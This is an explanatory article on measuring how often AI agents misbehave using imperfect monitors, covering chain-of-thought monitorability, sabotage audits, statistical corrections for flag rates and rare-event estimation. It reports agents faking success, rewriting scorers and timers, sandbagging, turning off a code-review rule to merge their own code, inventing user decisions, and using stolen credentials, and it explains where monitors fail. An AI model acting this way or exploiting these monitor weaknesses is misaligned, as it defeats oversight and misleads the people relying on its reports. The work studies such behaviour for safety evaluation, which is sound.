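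Longer reasoning helps a monitor only if it contains relevant steps. In one experiment, Guan and colleagues trained a model by rewarding reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The reasoning became much shorter, and the monitoring score fell. The score kept falling after the length levelled off, as the reasoning turned into filler such as the single word "Weasel".

Some misbehavior, such as falsely claiming success, needs no reasoning. In one set of tests, the agent lacked a tool or information that the task required, and it misbehaved if it claimed success anyway. The researchers found cases where the agent told this lie and its reasoning gave no sign of it. In their other tests of harmful actions, the only such cases they found seemed to come from wrong labels.

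METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured whether monitors catch more secret tasks when they can see an agent's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked agents to complete a software or research task while secretly carrying out a second one, such as copying a phrase into a file or installing a package with a known security hole. At a 5% false-positive rate, monitors caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's successful attempts when they could not see its reasoning and 80% when they could.

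Seeing the agent's reasoning helped more in ruling out guilt than in confirming it. It lowered the likelihood ratio for a transcript without a flag from 0.51 to 0.21, but raised the ratio for a flagged transcript only from about 10 to 16.

As the monitor, GPT-5 tended to miss secret tasks that the agent could do mostly in its hidden reasoning, with only a short answer to write in a notes file. It caught nearly every run in which the secret task took longer and left more traces. METR, which describes the work as early, used only six main tasks and nine secret ones and did not train the agents to hide their actions. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped monitors less when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that reasoning, or because monitors already caught that model very often.

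OpenAI tests for sandbagging by comparing a model's answers with and without a warning that showing advanced knowledge will prevent its deployment. A single wrong answer can't show whether the warning caused it, so the researchers sample 30 answers to each question under each condition. Even this comparison can mislead when sandbagging becomes rare. Late in one training run, monitors seemed to get worse at detecting it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this to chance. The warning had almost stopped affecting the model, but the analysis still included questions on which the model happened to do worse with the warning. When the researchers used some of the answers to select questions and the rest to score the monitor, too few questions remained to report a score.

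By late 2026, models could reason more without writing their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best model tested could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

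OpenAI's assessment also became less favorable during the year. In March, it published the post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. An overseer should therefore remeasure a true-positive rate from 2025 on the current agent before using it.

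### Expert sabotage among honest mistakes

The auditors in the research-sabotage experiment had long records but not the saboteur's private reasoning, and they did little better than guessing. They put the chance of sabotage at 50% or higher for 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, flagging at that threshold would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones in 10,000 audits, so 1.6% of flags would be correct.

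A stricter threshold doesn't clearly solve the problem. Auditors put the chance of sabotage at 90% or higher for two sabotaged assignments and no honest ones. But with only 49 honest assignments, the false-positive rate at that threshold could be as high as 5.9%, even if every audit were independent. The auditors caught only 3.6% of sabotage at that threshold, so honest work might still reach it more often than sabotaged work does.

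The best AI models did somewhat better than the human auditors, although they couldn't run experiments to check their assessments. GPT-6 Astra reached an AUROC of 0.74 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.73. With so few projects, the difference could be due to chance.

Auditors found more of the planted flaws when their results were combined. A single auditor identified 25% of the major flaws on average, counting a partial diagnosis as half. Taking the best diagnosis from two auditors raised this to 38%, and using every audit of a project raised it to 50%. Splitting the time among more people also seemed to help. Three 30-minute reports together scored 39%, while one 90-minute report scored 25%.

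These figures apply only if someone can pick out the correct diagnoses, and the auditors' confidence was a poor indicator of which were correct. Their median confidence was 30% in suggestions that matched a planted flaw and 20% in those that did not. Of the 33 planted flaws, major and minor, 16 were missed by every human auditor.

Finding a flaw also doesn't establish that someone put it there on purpose. In one sabotaged project, an auditor fully identified the planted flaw and still put the chance of sabotage below 50%. That can be a sensible judgment, because the honest projects also had weaknesses. Auditors gave the honest projects a median 40% chance of sabotage, compared with 54% for the sabotaged ones.

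### Overt cheating and stated intentions

Monitors do far better on METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from software and research tasks. It includes examples of sandbagging and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, about the most METR's staff could review during an evaluation, they caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

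Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, with newer models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Better monitors eliminated most of the misses on reward hacking but made little difference on sandbagging, perhaps because some sandbagging transcripts contain few signs of it.

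Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but cannot feasibly catch nearly every case because the false alarms multiply. An evaluator who knows a monitor's error rates can use them to correct the estimate, even when most individual flags are wrong.

A flag from the best MALT monitors has a likelihood ratio of about 16 or 17, compared with about 1.6 for a flag from the human auditors of sabotaged research. Both are far below 10,000, and the size of the gap is hard to see from AUROC. If suspicion scores for good and bad transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines what share of bad transcripts a monitor catches at each false-positive rate.

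| AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 0.008% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 9% | 0.03% |
| 0.74 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 0.91 | 60% | 3% |
| 0.96 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.9995 | 99.9% | 81% |

Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, and the MALT monitors caught more misbehavior at a 5% false-positive rate than the table predicts. But a monitor used to conclude that an individual agent misbehaved, when misbehavior is very rare, needs finely graded scores and an AUROC much closer to 1 than 0.96. METR's monitors rated transcripts from 0 to 10 but rarely gave intermediate scores, so there may be no threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.008%.

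MALT is also too small to verify such a rate. METR and its contractors confirmed 1,014 transcripts as benign. Even if a monitor that catches 80% of cases raised no false alarms on them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 0.3%, so its likelihood ratio could be as low as about 270. The dataset has another 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes are benign, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so a flag on one of them could be correct.

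MALT differs from the research-sabotage experiment mainly because its misbehavior is easier to recognise. In one case, OpenAI's o3 rewrote a scoring function so that every submission would pass, and noted in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept the result as genuine. Honest agents almost never do this, so the action alone has a very high likelihood ratio. Monitors can still miss overt cheating. When one agent altered a timer to make its code appear a thousand times faster, the monitor o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero.

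The sandbagging in MALT is mostly artificial. METR found no severe cases that arose naturally, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways, then had another model remove references to the instructions from the reasoning. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". Such a sentence gives a monitor nearly conclusive evidence of intent. When METR hid the reasoning, monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging, while their performance on reward hacking hardly changed. The reward hacking result rests on only a few cases with visible reasoning.

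The saboteur in the research experiment was a human expert who knew the honest result of each project and had days or weeks to plan. The auditors could see commands and file changes, but not the saboteur's thoughts or conversations with coding agents. They also had to distinguish sabotage from honest work that contained errors, whereas reviewers had confirmed that MALT's benign transcripts contained none of the behaviors in question.

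MALT is therefore the better guide to agents that cheat openly or write down their intentions, but the research experiment is more useful for understanding a capable agent that is trying to hide. METR does not consider good performance on MALT sufficient for detecting real-world risks. It expects that sophisticated sandbagging could look just like a weaker model's work, and that detecting it might require comparing results across many tasks.

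### Training a monitor on a handful of cases

The monitors tested on MALT were general-purpose models following a written prompt. Developers can also train a monitor on examples, but confirmed cases of real misbehavior are scarce. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from the research organisation FAR AI, examines this problem for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using one to ten positive examples.

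On average, the probes performed better with those few positive examples when the researchers also trained them on many negative examples rather than an equal number. Using a language model to generate extra positive examples from the real ones helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but generating too many made the probes worse. Probes on larger models also needed fewer positive examples. The study did not test sabotage, and a probe trained on ten examples of clumsy sabotage may not detect more careful attempts.

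A handful of cases is too few to measure a monitor's true-positive rate precisely. If a monitor catches 8 of 10 independent test cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate runs from 44% to 97%. Adding generated variants of the same ten cases does little to narrow the interval, because the variants are not independent.

Uncertainty about the true-positive rate matters more when a monitor raises no flag than when it raises one. If it raises no flag, the odds of sabotage might fall by less than half or by a factor of 40, depending on where in the interval the true-positive rate lies. Narrowing that interval requires more confirmed cases of misbehavior. If the monitor does raise a flag, the same uncertainty changes the flag's likelihood ratio by only about a factor of two. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate can matter far more. A monitor that raises no false alarms on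 100 innocent transcripts might have a false-positive rate of 3% or of 0.008%, which would make a flag's likelihood ratio about 27 or 10,000. Developers can usually reduce that uncertainty because they have plenty of innocent transcripts to test.

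## Measuring the misbehavior rate with an imperfect monitor

A manager who wants to know how often an agent misbehaves can start from a monitor's flags, but the raw share of flagged transcripts is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. A better estimate takes six steps:

1. Define the behavior precisely enough that two reviewers would usually label a transcript the same way.
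2. Calibrate the monitor on labelled transcripts, to measure its true-positive and false-positive rates.
3. Run it on the transcripts in question.
4. Review the flagged transcripts.
5. Review a random sample of the unflagged ones.
6. Calculate the rate, correcting for any errors that the reviews did not remove.

The measured misbehavior rate can depend heavily on how misbehavior is defined. Suppose an agent skips a required check, then goes back and runs it. Transluce counts that session as monitor evasion because its judge rates the session by the agent's worst moment, but a definition based on the final state of the code would not count it.

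### Correcting the flag rate

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage. The monitor flags 80% of those transcripts and 5% of the rest, so it raises 80 correct flags and 495 false ones. The flag rate is 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%.

Let p be the misbehavior rate, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. The flag rate f is then

f = pT + (1 − p)F = F + p(T − F)

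Solving for p gives

p = (f − F) / (T − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 1%, which is the correct rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when T equals F. A monitor with equal T and F flags good and bad transcripts equally often, so its flag rate carries no information about p.

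The manager doesn't know the false-alarm rate F exactly, though. If the 5% estimate comes from 25 false alarms on 500 innocent transcripts, chance could easily have produced 20 or 30 instead. The estimated misbehavior rate would be 2.3% with 20 false alarms and −0.3% with 30.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate formula for the total uncertainty. If the manager runs the monitor on n transcripts, and measures F on m₀ innocent transcripts and T on m₁ bad ones, the variance of the estimate is

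[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + p²T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)²

The table shows what each term adds to the standard error in the example, assuming the manager measured T on 100 bad transcripts.

| Quantity measured | Transcripts used | Standard error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10,000 | 0.31 points |
| False-positive rate | 500 innocent | 1.29 points |
| True-positive rate | 100 bad | 0.05 points |

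The two terms add up to about 1.3 percentage points, more than the 1% rate the manager wants to measure. Running the monitor on a million more transcripts would remove only the first term. Cutting the second term to 0.2 points would take about 20,700 innocent transcripts.

The formula can also make the uncertainty look too small. If the monitor raised no false alarms on the 500 innocent transcripts, the second term would be zero, although the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count before calculating the interval.

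To minimise the variance with a fixed number of calibration labels, the manager should label about 54 transcripts without misbehavior for every one with it. Lee and colleagues' shortcut for accurate judges gives a ratio of only about eight to one, because it uses the flag rate in place of the true misbehavior rate, and the two differ greatly here.

### Negative rates and borrowed calibrations

Negative estimates are common. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warned of them in surveys of COVID-19 infection and criticised the usual practice of treating a test's error rates as known. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalog. For one catalog, the researchers estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three labelled examples,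 and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for a single best guess, but such a zero is not evidence that the behavior never occurs, so the interval matters more. The study calculates its intervals by simulation, redrawing the research papers in its sample and both of the judge's error rates 10,000 times and recalculating the corrected rate each time.

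When a monitor raises no flags, there is no positive count to adjust for the monitor's errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checks a commercial agent's conversations with customers. The judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations, but it caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure, so the lack of flags was little evidence of how many conversations had gone wrong.

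Calibration can also go wrong when a manager takes it from another setting. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the labelled set has a different misbehavior rate from the transcripts being measured, so a manager measuring rare behavior can fill the labelled set with known cases. But T and F must be the same in both sets.

Suppose two agents each sabotage 1% of their episodes, but the second writes messier code, so the monitor flags 7% of its transcripts without sabotage instead of 5%. A manager who uses the first agent's calibration for both will estimate a rate of 3.6% for the second agent and conclude that it is much worse.

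Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind when Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Because the correction divides by that gap, a small calibration mismatch can cause a large error in the result. In Fiedler's tests, sharing one calibration between two models could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before comparing them.

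### When human labels alone do better

The manager could instead have people label a random sample of the transcripts and count the bad ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to combine such a sample with a monitor's flags. One is prediction-powered inference, which takes the overall flag rate and subtracts the amount by which the flag rate exceeds the true misbehavior rate in the labelled sample. A refined version, PPI++, gives the monitor less weight when its flags are less informative.

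Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The table applies their formulas to the example, with 500 randomly chosen transcripts labelled by people and 10,000 others seen only by the monitor.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.35 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.02 points |
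| Human labels alone | 0.44 points |
| PPI++ | 0.42 points |

Human labels alone do better than either of the first two methods, and PPI++ improves on them only slightly. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming that it can grade an unlimited number of cases. If the true rate is 1% and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad cases, it must be correct about 99% of the time. It can be less accurate when the true rate is near 50%. Even so, none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

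### Reviewing the flags and sampling the rest

A monitor is much more useful for choosing which transcripts people read. If reviewers read all 575 flagged transcripts and judge them correctly, they confirm 80 cases and dismiss 495 false alarms. The estimate then no longer depends on the false-positive rate. The manager knows that at least 0.8% of the transcripts contain sabotage, and dividing by the true-positive rate of 80% gives the full 1%. If the true-positive rate was measured on 100 bad transcripts, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points, less than a tenth of what it was before the review.

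Once reviewers check every flag, only the monitor's true-positive rate still needs measuring, so the manager should collect more bad transcripts for calibration rather than innocent ones. If the manager has only ten bad transcripts and the monitor caught eight, the misbehavior rate could be from 0.8% to 1.8%. The estimate will also be too low if those known cases are easier to catch than the ones in ordinary use.

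Sampling the unflagged transcripts tests this directly. The 20 cases the monitor missed are among 9,425 unflagged transcripts, or about one in 470, so reviewers need to read about 1,400 at random to expect to find three.

If they find three misses, the best estimate is 20 in total, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 59. Adding the 80 confirmed cases gives an overall rate between 0.84% and 1.4%. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 20 misses. Either way, the manager has paid for nearly 2,000 reviews, mostly of transcripts with nothing wrong.

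Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the sample of unflagged transcripts, because each case of sabotage found there counts as 6.7 cases in the estimate. If reviewers mislabel just 0.5% of the harmless transcripts as sabotage, they will report about seven false cases in 1,400, which adds 47 to the estimated number of cases the monitor missed. A second reviewer should therefore check every case found in this sample. Reviewers can also overlook sabotage, which lowers the estimate. If they recognise only half of the sabotage in both flagged and unflagged transcripts, the estimated rate will be about half the true rate.

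Hiding the monitor's verdict from the reviewers also helps. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases labels towards that verdict.

### Dividing a fixed review budget

Suppose the manager can pay for only 1,000 reviews. The simplest plan is to review 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from all 10,000. In a stratified plan, the manager samples flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, then scales each result up to the size of its group. In a score-weighted plan, a transcript's chance of review rises with its suspicion score. Each confirmed case then counts as 1 divided by its chance of review, so a case that had a 5% chance counts as 20 cases.

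The gain from score-weighting depends on whether the cases the monitor misses tend to score just below the flagging threshold. The table assumes that 15 of the 20 missed cases are among the 925 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts, and the other five are among the remaining 8,500. The standard errors are for the share of these 10,000 transcripts that contain sabotage.

| How to spend 1,000 reviews | Cases found, on average | Standard error |
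|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all transcripts | 10 | 0.30 points |
| All 575 flagged, 425 unflagged | 81 | 0.21 points |
| 315 flagged, 685 unflagged | 45 | 0.18 points |
| Score-weighted: 381 flagged, 224 near-misses, 395 others | 57 | 0.14 points |
| The 1,000 highest scores | about 87 | lower bound only |

Reading the transcripts with the highest scores finds the most sabotage, but it gives no information about the other 9,000. Reading every flagged transcript is also slightly inefficient for measuring the rate. About 315 are enough to estimate what share of flags are correct, and the remaining reviews are more useful on unflagged transcripts, where the uncertainty is greater. A manager who needs to act on individual cases may still prefer to read every flagged transcript.

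Score-weighting is riskier if a careful saboteur gets low scores. If all 20 misses were among the 8,500 least suspicious transcripts, the plan's standard error would rise from 0.14 to about 0.21 points. The estimate would still be right on average, provided every transcript had some chance of review. But it would depend heavily on how many low-scoring cases reviewers happened to find, because each one would add about 0.2 points to the estimated rate.

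### Transluce's coding sessions

Transluce drew the 8,600 sessions in its August 2026 study from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from its own staff's use of coding agents. Besides monitor evasion, it measured overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is.

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case of monitor evasion, an agent switched off the rule requiring a reviewer's approval, merged its own code, and switched the rule back on. In a severe case of overselling, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty replies, and the agent recorded sixteen decisions the user never made.

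To build each judge, the researchers gave Claude Fable a rough description of the behavior with examples and had it draft a detailed rubric, which they edited. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small set of transcripts they had labelled by hand. After revising the rubric several times, they had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. Claude Opus 5 served as the final judge.

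| Severe behavior | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These are flag rates, and the post describes how Transluce checked the judges but doesn't give their true-positive or false-positive rates. The results suggest that false alarms were rare. The monitor-evasion judge flagged at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, so its false-positive rate there was probably below 0.13%. At that rate, about six of the roughly 95 flags in SWE-chat would be false. However, the two collections differ, and the judge has few chances to raise a false flag in sessions with no review process.

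Misses are harder to rule out. The researchers mainly wanted to avoid false positives among severe cases, and told the judge to treat anything unknown as not severe. If the judge caught only half of the severe cases, the true rate of monitor evasion in SWE-chat would be close to 4%. Transluce found lies of omission especially hard to detect, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something the agent should have done. Without the full codebase, the judge also couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

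One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit rules about code review. The 1.9% rate therefore depends heavily on one person's way of working, and a confidence interval that assumes independent sessions is too narrow. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher. Some users also seemed to accept the shortcuts. Transluce warns against using the data to compare models, because people used different models for different tasks.

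### Sample sizes in a benchmark audit

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned their sample sizes in advance. They looked for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where the agent could find them, but the calculations are the same for misbehavior. Their monitors, which they call scanners, were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 following written instructions.

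To rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more after finding no flaws, they needed about 75 transcripts graded by people, assuming that people catch 80% of flaws, or about 120 graded by a scanner that catches half. To estimate a flaw rate below 10% to within 5 points, they needed about 200 transcripts. To measure a scanner's true-positive rate to within about 10 points, they needed 100 confirmed flaws. Finding that many by random sampling means reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain a flaw, or 10,000 if 1% do.

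The first two targets assume that people check every flag and dismiss the false ones. Without that check, a scanner can't show that the flaw rate is below its own false-positive rate. The GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools flagged about 11% of the transcripts that reviewers considered acceptable. It would flag about 11% of transcripts even in a benchmark with no flaws, so its raw flags could never show that fewer than 5% of transcripts have a flaw. Subtracting the false-positive rate can get below this limit, but it brings back the calibration error.

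To find enough flaws, Mohl and colleagues aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted each transcript by the number it represented. Reviewers confirmed 20 cases in which a task's required answer format was unclear. GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, an unweighted true-positive rate of 70%. But the six it missed came from a much larger group of mostly unread transcripts, so each represented more transcripts. Weighting lowered the estimate to 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%.

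Even with this design, the researchers never reached 100 confirmed flaws of any one type. They found 62 cases of exposed answers and 10 of broken tools. Their reviewers could also see the scanners' output, so the measured agreement may be too high.

### What reviewing long transcripts costs

An overseer can read a twelve-line change in minutes, but some agents work for days. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three investigators spent up to six days at OpenAI's offices and used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for running AI models.

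That comes to about $300 per transcript, although part of the money went on analysing more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. At the same price, reading 1,400 unflagged transcripts to find three missed cases would cost about $430,000. Speed was also a constraint, and OpenAI raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute during the investigation.

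Despite this spending, the investigators did not get a reliable human review. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and could check only some of its work. One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Their accounts also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

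AI reviewers that check a monitor's flags are a second imperfect monitor. To measure the reviewers' error rates, people still have to read some of the transcripts, including some that the reviewers cleared.

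## Estimating rates too low to observe

If misbehavior is so rare that no practical sample is likely to contain any, a manager can still put an upper bound on its rate, but clean transcripts can't show how far below that bound the true rate lies.

Suppose an agent sabotages a share p of its runs on some task. Among n independent runs, the number of sabotaged runs averages np, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 sabotaged runs, or 100/p runs in all. If p is one in 10,000, that is a million runs. An error of 50% requires only about 4/p runs, which is 40,000 at the same rate but four billion if p is one in a billion.

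### Importance sampling

A developer can often reduce this cost by sampling from a version of the agent that misbehaves more often, for example one with weakened safety training. This method, importance sampling, has four steps:

1. Run the altered version k times on the task.
2. Check each transcript for sabotage.
3. For each sabotaged transcript, calculate the probability that the original agent would have written it, and divide by the probability that the altered version would. This ratio is the transcript's weight.
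4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

Step 3 is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and the probability of a whole output is the product of these. If P₀(x) is the original agent's probability of producing transcript x, P₁(x) is the altered version's, and h(x) is 1 for sabotage and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P₀(xᵢ)/P₁(xᵢ)

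The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The altered version produces transcript x with probability P₁(x), and each appearance adds P₀(x)/P₁(x), so x contributes P₀(x) on average. Adding these contributions over all sabotaged transcripts gives the original agent's sabotage rate. The argument fails only if the original agent can produce a sabotaged transcript that the altered version cannot.

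Being right on average is not enough, though. Suppose the agent that rewrites the log script sometimes hides logins. It makes the loop stop early in one run in 50,000 and adds an exception for a particular username in one run in 12,500, for a total sabotage rate of one in 10,000. The table compares two altered versions, with each kind of sabotage simplified to a single transcript.

| Sabotage | Original agent | Version A | Weight | Version B | Weight |
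|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop stops early | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Username exception | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.8 |

With version A, every sabotaged run has the same weight, and 100 runs give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need a million runs to reach the same relative error.

Version B also sabotages half its runs, but it almost never uses the username exception. In 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that no exception appears, in which case the estimate is about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. If one exception does appear, its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 0.082%, eight times the true rate. The estimates average 0.01%, which is correct, but hardly any single estimate is close to it. Reducing the error to 10% would take 640,000 runs, so version B saves little.

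The developer may also have no warning of the problem. When no exception appears, the roughly 500 sabotaged runs all have equal weights, and the usual formula gives a relative error of only 3%. An effective sample size calculated from the weights would also look adequate, because it can't reflect a large weight that hasn't yet appeared.

Long outputs make large weights more likely, because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, a difference of about 5% in probability. Over 1,000 tokens, weights typically vary by a factor of five in either direction. The factor is about 150 over 10,000 tokens and more than 10²¹ over a million. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack produced more than a million tokens.

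*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of unstable estimates. For one prompt, direct sampling gave a rare event a probability of about 0.009%. A related method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, steers many partial responses towards the event and uses weights to correct for the steering. Its estimates averaged 0.015%, with a spread of 0.052 percentage points, and 7.5% of them were zero.

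### From single tokens to whole responses

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling on a very simple behavior. The researchers fed small models random strings, such as fragments of code or Spanish text, and estimated how often a particular token was the model's top choice for the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each kind. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

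Here the randomness was in the input, so the importance sampling methods searched for strings that made the target token more likely. One of them changed a string one token at a time, favoring changes that raised the model's score for the target. Wu and Hilton also extrapolated from the models' internal activity. They split the activity in each run into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turned 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

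Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew, partly because many estimates were zero, which their scoring rule can't handle. A developer facing an unknown rate may have no known probabilities to fit such a formula to. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a rule that can score zeros and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. In its tests on small models, the choice of penalty affected which method scored best. Penalising underestimates more heavily makes sense for safety decisions, since an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

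*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extended importance sampling to whole responses and used it to estimate how often a model would answer a fixed prompt harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

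To build an altered version of the model, the researchers partly removed a direction in its internal activity that is associated with refusing. Removing more of this direction produced more harmful responses but also made the importance weights more erratic. The researchers therefore moved the altered version back towards the original in two ways. They mixed the two models' token probabilities, and they let the altered version write the first few tokens and the original write the rest. Every token after the switch has a probability ratio of 1, so the length of the rest of the response doesn't affect the weight. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the combination of settings expected to give the most stable estimates.

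The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, although the researchers tested only 20 prompts for each.

These comparisons provide little evidence about much rarer behavior. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, and the researchers excluded requests that produced no harmful response in those samples. For one such request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful response at five in a trillion. Observing 10,000 harmless responses would show only that the probability is probably below one in 3,300.

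Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked their estimates at much lower probabilities. They compared them with independently estimated reference values for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For each event, they trained an altered model to make the event more likely while limiting how far the model drifted from the original. The training didn't need any examples of the event, which would be hard to collect if it is very rare.

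For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. Once the altered model was ready, each estimate needed only 128 samples, and about 95% of estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true value. That is imprecise, but plain sampling would need about 100 million runs to produce one event with a probability of one in 100 million. The comparison used appearances of particular tokens in text from GPT-2 Small, which is far smaller than any current agent.

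### Blending two models

A method from May 2026 blends the original and altered models instead of weighting their responses. Each model gives every possible next token a score, and the blend converts a weighted average of the two models' scores into probabilities. Misbehavior is common when the altered model has most of the weight and becomes rarer as the original's weight grows. If the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line as that weight grows, a developer can measure the rate where it is high and extend the line to estimate the original model's rate.

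For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version with its refusals removed, the line was roughly straight once the rate fell below 50%. The test used harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row, and the task was to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Blending did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling.

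AUROC measures how well the method ranks requests. It would be the same if every estimated rate were ten times too low, so the 30-fold saving may not apply to measuring a rate. Blending also has no equivalent of the rare, heavily weighted transcripts that make importance sampling correct on average. With version B of the log-script agent, the developer would see almost nothing but early-stopping loops in the blends where sabotage is common. The line would then give a rate of about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate, and adding runs to those blends would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

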